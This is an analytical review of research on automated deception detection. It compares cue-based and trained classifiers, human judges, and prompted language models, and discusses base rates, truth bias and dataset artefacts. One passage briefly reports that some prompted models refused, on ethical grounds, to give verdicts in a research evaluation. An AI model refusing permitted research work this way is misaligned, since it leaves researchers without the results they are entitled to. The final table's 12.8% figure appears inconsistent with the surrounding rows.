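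Makers of commercial voice-stress analysis devices claim that the devices can detect stress from vocal changes too slight for a listener to hear, and that this stress reveals lying. The method has the same flaw as the polygraph, because a truthful person under suspicion may also be stressed. In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the National Research Council also considered these devices and found little or no scientific basis for using them instead. The Columbia results don't support the makers' claims either. The classifiers learned from labelled lies and truths, and a slightly higher peak pitch doesn't show that a machine can detect stress or that stress indicates lying.

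### How far one cue goes

Hauch pooled 44 studies, with 11,680 statements in total, in which software counted words or other features of the text. Hauch compared 79 cues and expressed each result as g, the difference between the average lie and the average truth, measured in standard deviations.

Loconte and colleagues convert g into accuracy with a short formula:

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

It assumes that lies and truths are equally common, and that their scores on a cue follow two bell curves of the same width whose peaks are g apart. The best cutoff is halfway between the peaks, g/2 from each. Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, so Φ(g/2) is the share of each group on the correct side of the cutoff. If g is 0, the curves coincide and accuracy is 50%.

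The average absolute value of g across all the results was 0.26. Half of that is 0.13, and Φ(0.13) is 0.552, so a typical cue used alone would be right 55.2% of the time, about as often as an unaided person. The table applies the formula to some of the cues that the theories predict.

| Cue | More common in | Size of g | Accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words (such as nouns and verbs) | Truths | 0.48 | 59.5% |
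| Anger words | Lies | 0.27 | 55.4% |
| Number of words | Truths | 0.24 | 54.8% |
| Exclusive words | Truths | 0.24 | 54.8% |
| First-person pronouns | Truths | 0.14 | 52.8% |
| Motion verbs | Lies | 0.09 | 51.8% |
| Words for the senses | Truths | 0.06 | 51.2% |

These cues all differ in the direction that at least one theory predicts, and the predictions about mental effort hold up best. Other predictions failed. Liars and truth-tellers didn't differ reliably in their use of time or space words, which is a serious problem for the computer version of Reality Monitoring, though Hauch notes that human coders have had more success with such details. Liars hedged slightly less, with words like "maybe" and "perhaps", although they were expected to hedge more. Programs built specifically to detect deception didn't generally find larger differences than all-purpose word counters. The count of checkable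 details does better than most single cues, with a g of 0.49 according to Loconte and colleagues, but that corresponds to an accuracy of only 59.7%.

The figure of 0.26 overstates the average effect because it ignores the sign of each result. It would be the true average only if every result had come out in the predicted direction, and many did not. With the signs included, the average was −0.01, which is unsurprising because some cues should be higher in lies and others in truths. Ignoring the sign also makes chance differences look like effects. In a study with 103 statements, the median in Hauch's collection, a cue unrelated to lying would still show a difference of about 0.16 on average by chance.

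### How weak cues add up

A classifier doesn't have to rely on one cue. Suppose it adds up k cues that each have the same g, and that they are independent, meaning that among liars, or among truth-tellers, a high score on one says nothing about the score on another. Every cue adds g to the distance between the average lie and the average truth, so the total distance is k × g. The random variation grows too, but only by a factor of √k, because unrelated ups and downs partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the combined difference:

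combined g = g × √k

With four independent cues of typical strength (0.26 each), the combined difference is 0.52 and accuracy rises to 60%. It would take about 25 such cues, with a combined difference of 1.3, to reach 74%, which is about the pooled accuracy of the trained classifiers. The earlier estimate of about 68% for several cues combined, from *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), corresponds to about 13 such cues.

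Real cues overlap, so finding 25 distinct ones can be hard even though LIWC alone has more than 70 categories. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues used eleven features to represent mental effort, including the numbers of sentences, words, different words, syllables, content words and different content words. All six go up when a person says more, so once one is included, the other five add very little information.

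If every pair of cues has the same correlation r, the formula becomes:

combined g = g × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0.1 between cues reduces the combined difference for 25 cues from 1.3 to about 0.7, and the accuracy from 74% to 64%. Adding more cues then hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give only 66%. These figures are only a rough guide, because actual cues differ in strength and in how much they overlap, and a trained classifier can weight them accordingly. Still, 74% is hard to explain by combining typical word counts. A classifier that scores this high has either found stronger cues or learned something about the test statements other than whether they are lies.

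### Cues that change direction

The cues also have to differ between lies and truths in the same direction wherever the program is used. Suppose that 5 of the 25 independent cues reverse in a new setting while the program keeps its old weights. Those five now count against the correct answer and cancel five of the others, so the combined difference falls from 1.3 to 0.78 and the accuracy from 74% to 65%.

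Reversals like this are common. In four of the five experiments by Newman and colleagues, liars used more negative emotion words than truth-tellers, but in the fifth, where students talked about people they knew, truth-tellers used more. Hauch found that liars said "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers when the event was unpleasant, and more when it was neutral. That makes some sense, since someone denying wrongdoing has a reason to stay out of the story that someone describing an ordinary task lacks. *On lying and being lied to* reports that in typed conversations between two people, liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and used more words for the senses, the reverse of what the theories of mental effort and Reality Monitoring predict. In the arguments that Velutharambath and colleagues collected, the usual cues had almost no relation to lying.

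Verbal signs of lying also vary by culture. Hauch cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which White British participants used first-person pronouns most when telling the truth, while North African participants used them most when lying. Velutharambath and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which liars refer to themselves less in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones, where talking about oneself can help preserve social harmony. A program trained on British statements would therefore treat a North African liar's frequent first-person pronouns as a sign of honesty, and a truthful North African's less frequent use of them as a sign of lying. People from cultures that leave more to context also tend to spell out less, so they may give fewer details even when telling the truth.

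Grammar can also distort the counts. In Spanish, "soy Bob" means "I am Bob", but the "I" is part of the verb, so a program that looks for separate pronouns finds none. Newman and colleagues warned that their formula might work only for English, and perhaps only for American English. Only four of Hauch's 44 studies used statements in other languages (two in Spanish, one in Dutch and one in Arabic), so there is little evidence for correcting the formula.

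People who have to give their account in a foreign language may be at the greatest risk of being wrongly judged to be lying. Speaking a second language takes mental effort, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which it made truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, as liars' accounts are expected to be. A program that treats signs of effort as signs of lying would be more likely to label these people's truthful accounts as lies.

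## Trained classifiers compared with human judges

Some sets of lies are much easier to detect than others, so the fairest way to compare people with programs is to have both judge the same statements. Averages over many studies draw on more evidence, but the people and programs in those studies usually judged different statements.

### Interviews about holidays

In the study mentioned earlier, Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues compared untrained judges, experts and classifiers on 62 transcripts of Italian interviews about holidays. The speakers were volunteers in their twenties with little at stake. Thirty-two described a holiday they had taken 12 to 18 months before, and 30 made one up entirely. Each spoke freely for about two minutes and then answered questions they were unlikely to have prepared for, such as whether anything had forced them to change their plans.

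The untrained judges were 121 volunteers, who each read five or six transcripts and rated their credibility from 1 to 10. The 36 experts first watched a video lesson on Reality Monitoring with two worked examples. They then scored each transcript on the eight criteria and added up the scores before rating it. The term "expert" is used loosely here, since 19 were psychology students and only five worked in forensic psychology.

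The untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time (the paper's results section gives 54.1%) and the experts 59.4%. Calling every transcript truthful would have been right 51.6% of the time, and neither group did reliably better than that. The experts' lead over the untrained judges could also be due to chance.

The researchers trained four standard classifiers, including logistic regression. With only the Reality Monitoring features, the classifiers did no better than the experts. When the researchers added their eleven features for mental effort, the best classifier reached 69.4%. In the last experiment, they computed 128 features of many kinds without relying on theory, kept the 20 that best distinguished real holidays from invented ones, and reached 77.3%.

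The researchers tested all of these classifiers with nested cross-validation. They ran ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and, within each training set, ran a second cross-validation to choose the classifier's settings, so the transcripts held back for testing had no influence on the settings. They repeated the whole procedure three times with different random divisions of the transcripts.

Even so, both headline figures are probably too high. Each is the best of 12 results, because the researchers applied the four methods to the free account, the answers, and the two together. The 12 results average about 62% with the theory-based features and 67% with the others. Picking the best score afterwards favors combinations that did well by chance. Chance matters a lot with only 62 transcripts, where a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

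The 77.3% figure may have another problem. The researchers seem to have chosen the 20 features using all 62 transcripts, including the ones they later tested on, judging by the order in which they describe their steps. If so, the test transcripts helped shape the classifier, which is a milder form of testing on the training data.

The theory-based result is also odd in one respect. Unexpected questions are supposed to make lying harder, so signs of mental effort should be clearest in the answers to them. But the best classifier was right only 60.8% of the time on those answers alone, compared with 69.4% on the free accounts. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues suggest that longer passages give a classifier more information. It's also possible that the features didn't measure mental effort.

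### Plans for the weekend

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Participants recruited online wrote a true statement about something they intended to do the next weekend. They then saw the plans of four other participants and wrote a false statement in which they claimed to have a plan they did not intend to carry out. They earned £2 if a reader believed the lie.

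It was sensible to have participants lie about activities taken from other people's true plans. The same activities appear in both the lies and the truths, so a classifier can't gain much accuracy by learning, for example, that liars talk about hiking. But everyone wrote the true statement first, so some of the differences a classifier finds could come from the order in which the statements were written.

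After removing statements that were too short or didn't follow the instructions, the researchers had 1,536 statements from 768 people. They used these to fine-tune BERT, which means training this pretrained language model further on labelled lies and truths. In five-fold cross-validation, the model was right 66.86% of the time. Another 510 people each judged one statement without seeing the model's prediction. They knew that half of the statements were lies and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They were right 46.47% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

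The percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report work out to these counts for the 510 statements in the judging task:

| | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, out of 255 | 40 | 206 |
| Truths believed, out of 255 | 197 | 135 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 510 | 237 (46.5%) | 341 (66.9%) |

The classifier detected five times as many lies as the human judges did, but it also labelled 120 true statements as lies, compared with 58 for the judges. Its accuracy on true statements was barely better than chance. The judges labelled only 98 of the 510 statements as lies, even though they knew that half were lies.

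The classifier's 20-point lead depends on the even split between lies and truths. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and accuracy on lies and on truths stayed the same for both, people would be right about 71% of the time and the classifier about 56%. A stricter cutoff for calling a statement a lie would help the classifier in that case, but it would catch fewer lies. The lead is also partly due to an unusually poor group of human judges. Against the 54% that people average elsewhere, it would be about 13 points.

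### Recordings

In the claim that listeners do worse than chance on the Columbia-SRI-Colorado Corpus, "chance" does not mean 50%. In *Human Detection of Deceptive Speech*, Enos, Benus and colleagues describe how the corpus was collected. The 32 speakers took tests in six areas, supposedly to see whether they matched a profile based on top entrepreneurs. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone scored too high in two areas, too low in two and as required in two. The speakers then tried to persuade an interviewer that they matched the profile in all six, and those who succeeded were entered in a $100 prize draw. As they talked, they pressed one of two hidden pedals to mark each statement as entirely true or as containing some deception.

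Another 32 people each listened to two complete interviews and judged whether the speaker was lying in each stretch of speech the speaker had marked with the pedals, and whether the speaker was lying about the score in each area. They were right about 58.2% of the stretches and 47.8% of the scores.

Enos and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Always saying "truth" is right for 63.9% of the stretches, and always saying "lie" is right for 63.6% of the scores. The listeners did worse than the baseline on both. But 58.2% is fairly ordinary for human judges, and it falls below the baseline only because the speakers told the truth more often than not. Unlike a classifier, which learns that proportion from its labelled examples, a listener has to guess it.

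The best program at the time judged short, sentence-like units from the same interviews, using the words, the sound and some information about the particular speaker. It was right 66.4% of the time, only about six points better than the 60.2% it would have scored by always answering "truth". The listeners scored about six points below their own baseline, so the program had a real advantage over them. The best of the 32 listeners scored 71%, though on speech that was divided differently and no doubt with some luck.

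Larger collections have produced better results. For the collection of lying games between English and Mandarin speakers, Levitan reports in a doctoral thesis that the best classifier was right almost 70% of the time. That is about 13 points higher than the speakers' partners managed, but lower than the 75% that Levitan and colleagues reported for the same collection. In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues later built a game called LieCatcher to collect listeners' judgments of recorded interviews, so that researchers can compare the speech people distrust with the speech that is actually deceptive.

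Some of the most recent work combines the voice with the face, which makes it hard to tell how much a classifier learns from speech. In the competition described in *SVC 2026* (2026), entrants receive measurements of facial movement and emotional expression along with the sound. One of the competition's datasets has 862 deceptive utterances and 187 truthful ones, so a program that calls every utterance a lie would be right 82% of the time.

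### The average over 25 years

The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues covers far more kinds of lies than any single comparison. They found 289 reports, published over 25 years, that described 6,136 classifiers. Their pooled estimate uses the 3,653 classifiers, tested on 97 datasets, whose reports gave an accuracy and enough detail about the data and the testing. Classifiers tested on the same statements tend to get similar scores, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for this and for similarities between results from the same report. The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, with a 95% interval from 71.2% to 77.4%.

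The estimate includes every classifier in each report, so it avoids the inflation that comes from counting only the best of, say, twelve, though it may have other problems. The usual tests for publication bias were not possible because studies of classifiers rarely report the statistics those tests need.

The classifiers also used much less varied data than their number suggests. More than half of the reports reanalyzed existing data, and about a quarter used the same collections of genuine and fake hotel reviews. In *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) counted only 134 separate datasets across 246 of the reports. Most of the datasets are hard to get, which makes the results hard to check. The team could download 46 and wrote to the 82 researchers responsible for the rest, of whom 11 replied and three sent data.

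The 74.4% assumes equal numbers of lies and truths. As one class becomes more common, the classifiers lose their lead over a rule that always gives the common answer:

| Share of the more common class | Average classifier | Always giving the common answer | Classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 50% | 24 points |
| 60% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |
| 90% | 83.6% | 90% | −6 points |

Always guessing the more common class becomes more accurate than the average classifier when that class makes up about 82% of the statements, according to the curve that Loconte and colleagues fitted.

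The classifiers may still detect some lies in such data. A classifier that correctly identifies 84% of the lies and 84% of the truths is 84% accurate whatever the proportion of lies, and it would be far more useful than a rule that never catches a lie.

### Is there a ceiling?

The estimate by Loconte and colleagues is close to the earlier figures for hand coding (about 70%) and for interviews that add to the mental load (71%). Because these methods have little in common, the researchers take the agreement as a sign that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

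Weak cues limit how accurate any method can be. Progress has also been slow. Although researchers moved from counting words to neural networks and language models over 25 years, these kinds of model differ in accuracy by a few percentage points.

Many classifiers must score above the average, and many below it. The interval from 71.2% to 77.4% shows how precisely the researchers know the average. It would narrow as more studies were added, even if individual classifiers continued to score anywhere from 50% to 100%.

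The spread is wide. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) fine-tuned the same six language models on seven datasets. Two of these consist of news and political claims, and the table gives the best result for each of the other five. The scores are weighted F1, which reflects both missed lies and false accusations and is usually close to accuracy when lies and truths are about equally common.

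| Statements | Number | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 236 | 100% |
| Hotel reviews | 1,600 | 92.5% |
| Testimony in US trials | 121 | 77.8% |
| Testimony in Italian courts | 2,147 | 72.0% |
| Essays giving real or pretended opinions | 1,212 | 69.7% |

The models and the procedure were the same throughout, so the differences come mainly from the statements and partly from chance. The 77.8% for US trials comes from a test on about a dozen statements. When the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation instead, the best of the six models scored 62.9%.

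But scores far above 75% would disprove the ceiling only if the classifiers achieved them by detecting lies. Samaradiwakara and colleagues attribute the perfect score on book reviews to dataset artefacts, which are differences between the lies and truths that come from how researchers collected them. Some lies also seem to be harder to detect than the ceiling would suggest. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the eight classifiers were between 55% and 64% accurate on embedded lies, and the best was a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3. Because the limit depends so much on the kind of lie and how researchers collect it, it is hard to express as one number for the whole field.

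The accuracy figures for the different methods also agree less closely than they appear to. As noted earlier, the figures for hand coding are probably inflated, and a newer estimate for demanding interviews is only 55% to 60%. If the true figures for these methods are in the low sixties or below, they fall short of the classifiers' 70% to 75%. The methods are also more closely related than they seem, because many classifiers count the same kinds of details that coders look for, in statements that participants produced under similar instructions. A shared limit on accuracy could therefore come from the way researchers collect lies rather than from lying itself.

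The evidence on large language models is also limited. They account for 511 of the 3,653 classifiers and come from only 12 reports. Most were general models that researchers simply asked for a verdict, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well such models could perform with training. Work from 2026 is missing because Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025 and repeated the search in January 2026 to cover the rest of 2025. The repeat search left out one major computer science library whose search results had become unreliable.

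To show that there is a ceiling, researchers would need to keep the statements the same and see whether accuracy stops rising with better models and more training data. Averages can't show this, since newer models may have been tried on harder lies. Borgese and colleagues' archive of 387,995 statements from 41 datasets, all in one format, makes such a test more practical. Loconte and colleagues claim less than the word "ceiling" suggests. They expect the ceiling to hold under current research practices, and they hope that training one model on many collections at once will raise it.

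### How large the advantage is

The pooled figures for classifiers and unaided people differ by 20 points, but they come from very different material. The people mostly watched videos of strangers, while much of the research on classifiers uses text that people typed, and about two in five reports concern fake reviews. For classifiers tested on data from offline experiments, which are closest to the studies of human judges, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 62%. That would cut the classifiers' lead to 8 points. The 62% is a rough estimate from 21 reports, with an interval from 45% to 76%.

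Comparing classifiers and human judges on the same statements avoids this problem. The table includes two such comparisons from earlier sections, one using the essays and videos about abortion and the other using the Columbia lying game.

| Statements | Unaided people | Classifier | Classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on abortion | 52% | 61% | 9 points |
| Answers in the lying game | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
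| Weekend plans | 46% | 67% | 20 points |
| Holiday interviews, features from theory | 55% | 69% | 15 points |
| Holiday interviews, features chosen from the data | 55% | 77% | 23 points |

The classifiers beat the human judges in every comparison, by 9 to 23 points. Some of these leads are overstated, for the reasons given above, and 10 to 20 points is a more cautious estimate. This estimate applies to classifiers trained on other statements from the same collection. In the study by Newman and colleagues, a program trained on other topics was no more accurate than people on the two topics besides abortion.

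In the pooled figures, classifiers are only three to five percentage points more accurate than people who use a good method. Even that advantage may not exist, because the classifiers' interval begins at 71.2%. If the human figures are inflated, the real gap is larger, but many of the classifiers' scores may be inflated too.

The only direct comparison here comes from the holiday interviews, where the best classifiers beat the experts by 10 and 18 points. But those experts did far worse than the roughly 70% usual for Reality Monitoring, and classifiers limited to the same criteria did just as badly. Reality Monitoring therefore seems to have suited these interviews poorly. Coders might have done better if they had also looked for the features that helped the classifiers.

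The clear advantage of classifiers over trained people is that they are cheap to run. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues point out that the human methods need either a face-to-face interview or someone to score every transcript, which becomes expensive with large numbers of statements. This expense matters much more to a website with millions of reviews to check than to a detective with one suspect, who could have a trained coder score the interview.

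## Language models asked to judge without training for the task

Training a classifier takes hundreds of labelled lies and truths, ideally of the same kind as the statements it will judge. People outside research rarely have these. A general language model doesn't need them, so anyone can paste in a statement and ask whether the writer is lying.

A language model asked to detect lies without training for the task relies on what it learned about lying from its general training text, which presumably includes folklore as well as research. It hasn't learned from labelled statements which features matter or where to put the cutoff between truth and lie, so its cutoff depends on how the developer trained it and how the user words the question.

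Skipping the training has one advantage. A prompted model can't learn that the lies in a certain collection happen to be about restaurants, so accidents of that kind should inflate its score less. (The protection is incomplete, since some of the usual collections have been online for years and a model may have met them, labels included, in its training text.)

### Telling lies from truths, and being quick to say "lie"

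Markowitz and Levine tested whether prompted models do better when given a theory of deception. They took 700 statements from five published collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, testimony in US trials, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating at a trivia game. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged every statement under seven theories, with and without extra reading, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

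The model's instructions always included the main principles of one theory. For the extra reading, the researchers gathered 50 academic works, asking the theorists to choose them where possible. They split the works into 5,808 passages. For each statement, software picked the six most relevant passages and added them to the question.

The models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as unaided people. A program that always answered "truthful" would have done better, scoring 59.4%, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. The extra reading made almost no difference to accuracy (54.5% with it, 54.6% without), but changing the theory moved the share of statements judged truthful from 32.2% to 88.1%.

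The last column of the table averages the accuracy on truths and the accuracy on lies, which gives the score the models would get if half of the statements were lies.

| Theory in the instructions | Main idea | Judged truthful | Accuracy | Accuracy if half were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest | 88% | 58% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars leave out, distort or blur information | 68% | 53% | 49% |
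| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener as they talk | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| Four-factor theory | Lying brings arousal, emotion, effort and self-control | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions escape involuntarily | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are richer and messier | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | Honest accounts contain details that can be checked | 32% | 55% | 59% |

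When their instructions included truth-default theory, the models correctly judged 89% of the truths and 13% of the lies. Their overall accuracy of 58% is the second highest in the table, but only because most of the statements were true. With the verifiability approach, they correctly judged 39% of the truths and 78% of the lies. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding, but no more information about whether a statement was a lie.

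That conclusion fits five of the seven theories, whose scores in the last column are all within about two points of chance. It is a little too strong for the other two, the verifiability approach and the theory of details and complications, which reach 59% or 60%. Both concern things the model can find in a text, unlike theories about facial expressions or nerves. But the gain seems to come mainly from the hotel reviews. With the details theory and no extra reading, the models judged 71% of the reviews correctly, but only 52% of the opinions about friends.

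The cheating interviews show how much a cutoff alone can change accuracy. In one of the two sets, 94 of the 112 interviewees were telling the truth. With the extra reading, the models judged 85% of the interviewees truthful under truth-default theory and were right 74% of the time. Under interpersonal deception theory, they judged 22% truthful and were right 29% of the time. If half of the interviewees had been lying, and the models had judged liars and truth-tellers as accurately as before, their overall accuracy would have been 50% and 46%, so they had no useful ability to pick out the liars under either theory.

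Markowitz and Levine call the runs without extra reading the baseline, but the instructions for those runs already included a theory. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of adding a theory to a plain question. It also gives only a rough idea of which model is best, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the four, was also the most inclined to answer "truthful". That tendency alone raises accuracy when most statements are true.

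### The wording of the question

Even without any theory, the wording of the question and the choice of model can change the share of statements judged truthful. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* compares eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three versions of the question. When the question was simply whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 54.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), judged 57.5% truthful and was right 67% of the time.

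o3 did better, at 74.5%, when the question began by warning that the text might be deceptive. When the question stated that exactly half of the texts were lies, it scored 67% again. With only 200 reviews, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The paper also cites earlier results by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5 called more than 99% of statements truthful. When the question included the true proportion of lies, that share fell to 67%.

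On average, the reasoning models in the main comparison judged 59% of the reviews truthful, and the other models 71%. The paper suggests that working step by step interrupts a tendency to answer "truthful" by default. With the neutral question, however, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, compared with 60% for its ordinary model V3, and the accuracy of both was close to chance. So reasoning doesn't reliably reduce truth bias, and o3's better score may have other causes.

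### A bias that changes with the setting

Prompted models can lean toward "truthful" on some material and toward "lie" on other material, which makes their bias harder to correct for. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted to play various characters, judged recordings of people. The model did best on people describing their feelings about friends, with 57.7% accuracy, and it judged 71.7% of those statements truthful. In interrogations about cheating, it labelled more than three quarters of the interviewees liars.

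Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that in one of these experiments, the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. The average of the two is 52.7%, barely above chance.

The model did worst on interviews in which people usually score above 70%. With a realistic mix of lies and truths, it scored 15.9%. If most of these interviewees were honest, as in the cheating interviews of the 2026 study, the model must have labelled the great majority of honest people liars.

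Markowitz and Levine later summarized the experiments, writing that the character the model played, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias.

The same swing appears in their 2026 results. Under four of the seven theories, and without extra reading, the models judged between 83% and 92% of the hotel reviews truthful, but only 25% to 36% of the interviews in the larger cheating set. Half of the reviews were fake and 84% of the interviewees were honest, so the models judged more statements truthful in the set that contained more lies. Perhaps an interview about cheating looks like a situation in which people lie. A correction that suits reviews would make the errors worse in an interrogation, where a false accusation does more harm.

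### Adding labelled examples to the question

A user who has a few statements labelled as lies or truths can include them in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives the model some information about what lies and truths look like in that collection.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried this with up to ten examples. They either drew the examples at random or had software choose the ones most similar to the statement being judged. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with each method and the best result for a language model they fine-tuned on text from the same collection.

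| Statements | GPT-4o, random examples | GPT-4o, similar examples | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony in US trials (121) | 71.7% | 79.6% | 76.3% |
| Opinions about friends (320) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| Hotel reviews (1,600) | 68.4% | 74.5% | 92.3% |

The trial result is far better than any in the studies by Markowitz and Levine. In their 2026 study, the four models were right about 60% of the time on the same transcripts under most of the theories. Labelled examples probably account for part of the difference. When Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o no examples but added descriptions of the speaker's gestures, the video or the sound, it scored 65% or 66%.

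The 79.6% figure warrants caution, however. It is the best result from several set-ups, and with 121 clips the margin of error is about seven points either way. The labels come from trial outcomes, so the score measures agreement with the courts. The similar examples chosen for a clip could include others from the same trial, whose labels would be clues to the outcome. Because the trials were public, GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of their outcomes.

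Miah and colleagues found part of the reason that similar examples helped with the hotel reviews. About seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake one were also fake, so the examples' labels alone were a clue to the answer. For opinions about friends, the similar examples were split about evenly between lies and truths, and GPT-4o stayed close to chance.

One or two examples may not help a language model much. *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) tested small open models on reviews and personal opinions in five languages. Adding one randomly chosen truth and one randomly chosen lie to the question improved the results only marginally. Fine-tuned versions did consistently better, and their lead was largest in English and Dutch.

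Some of the prompted models failed to give usable verdicts because they ignored the required format or refused on ethical grounds. On one English collection, Llama 2 gave a usable verdict only 30% of the time when prompted with two examples.

Loconte and colleagues also suspect that large models trail trained classifiers in their data because of prompting rather than any weakness in the models themselves. The results for reviews and opinions about friends support this explanation. The trial transcripts are an exception, perhaps because 121 statements are too few for fine-tuning to help much.

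Asking a model to explain its verdicts doesn't make up for the missing training. When Miah and colleagues did this, every model did worse on the trial transcripts, and performance elsewhere improved only occasionally. In its explanations, Llama 3.1 linked detail with honesty and vagueness with lying, much as the theories do. On hotel reviews, its verdicts were right 65% of the time when the explanation mentioned specific details. But people are often vague when they talk honestly about their feelings. Llama 3.1 called 16 statements about friends deceptive, citing vagueness, and 11 of them were true.

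### A newer model, tested on pairs

*Lie detection and language models*, published in August 2026 by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear, tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the opinions about friends from the Miami University Deception Detection Database. For the database, 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. People who watched videos of these descriptions correctly judged whether the speaker was lying 51.8% of the time.

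GPT-5.6 Sol received transcripts of statements in pairs. Both statements in a pair came from the same speaker and expressed the same attitude, such as liking, but one was true and the other was a lie. The model correctly identified which was which in 110 of 159 pairs, or 69.2%.

Choosing from a pair is easier than judging a single statement, so the figure needs converting. The earlier model of two bell curves works here too, with g as the distance between the average deception scores of lies and truths, in standard deviations. In a pair, the model is right whenever the lie has the higher score. The gap between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as one score does, so the formula for pairs differs slightly from the one for single statements:

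accuracy on pairs = Φ(g/√2)

accuracy on single statements = Φ(g/2)

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy of 69.2% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements. The pair accuracy means that g/√2 is 0.50, so g is 0.71 and Φ(g/2) is 0.64. With only 159 pairs, any single-statement accuracy from 59% to 69% is plausible.

Even 64% may be slightly too high. The formula treats the two scores as unrelated, but some people probably sound more deceptive than others whether or not they are lying. Comparing two statements by the same person cancels out this difference, but it still affects judgments of single statements.

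Still, 64% is better than the 55.7% that GPT-4o scored on the same collection with labelled examples. This is some evidence that newer models are better at the task, though it comes from one small experiment with a different set-up. Developers have since released stronger models, and neither this result nor the older ones show how well those would do.

### What a small model's activations contained

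Philosophy bear also trained a classifier on the same statements, using a much smaller language model, Ministral-3-8B. The blogger recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, instead of asking it for a verdict. The blogger then fitted one logistic regression to the activations for statements of liking and another to those for statements of dislike. On statements left out of the fitting, the regressions classified 238 of 318 correctly, or 74.8%.

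On pairs, the classifier was right 139 times out of 159 (87.4%), compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reached 94.3% when it could also use the same speaker's other two statements and their labels, though Philosophy bear treats that figure as provisional. So a small model's activations can contain information about a statement that a far larger model doesn't use when simply asked for a verdict, but extracting that information requires labelled examples.

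(The classifier's results also give a check on the conversion. By the formula, 87.4% on pairs should mean 79% on single statements, about four points more than the classifier actually scored. If GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for the same speaker are related to a similar degree, its accuracy on single statements would be closer to 61% than 64%.)

The information wasn't about lying as such, however. If the classifier had found general signs of deception, a regression trained on statements of liking should also have worked on statements of dislike. Philosophy bear found that it did worse than chance. The best explanation is that the activations reflected how the speaker really felt:

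| What the speaker claims | Really likes the person | Really dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
| To like the person | Truth | Lie |
| To dislike the person | Lie | Truth |

Signs of real affection indicate that someone is telling the truth when they claim to like a person, and lying when they claim to dislike them. A regression trained on one kind of claim therefore labels truths as lies and lies as truths when applied to the other. Philosophy bear's two regressions avoided this problem because each handled only one kind of claim.

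Philosophy bear points out that a program that can detect feelings people are trying to hide is worrying in itself. But it can expose a lie only when the lie is about those feelings. Someone who invents an alibi for Saturday night may have no hidden liking or dislike for the program to find.

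## Whether high scores show that lies are being detected

If a classifier sorts new statements into lies and truths much better than chance, it seems natural to conclude that it detects lies. The conclusion depends on two premises:

1. The labels are right, so the statements labelled as lies are lies and the others are truthful.
2. The lies and truths in the dataset differ only in being lies or truths.

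If both premises are true, only lying, or its effects on how people write and speak, can explain the score. If either is false, the classifier may have learned something else, and a test on held-out statements from the same collection can't reveal this.

### How good the labels are

Loconte and colleagues graded the ground truth in the 289 reports they reviewed. The table shows how common each grade is and the accuracy their statistical model predicts for classifiers tested on data of that grade.

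| Grade of ground truth | Basis for the labels | Share of reports | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | Researchers can check each statement, for example against a video or a mock crime | 12.46% | 82.2% |
| Clear but not verifiable | Researchers tell participants to lie or be truthful, and trust that they do | 38.06% | 87.9% |
| Directly inferred | A plausible indirect sign, such as a judge's decision | 25.95%, together with the next grade | 77.0% |
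| Indirectly inferred | A weak sign, such as other people's impressions | (see above) | 12.8% |

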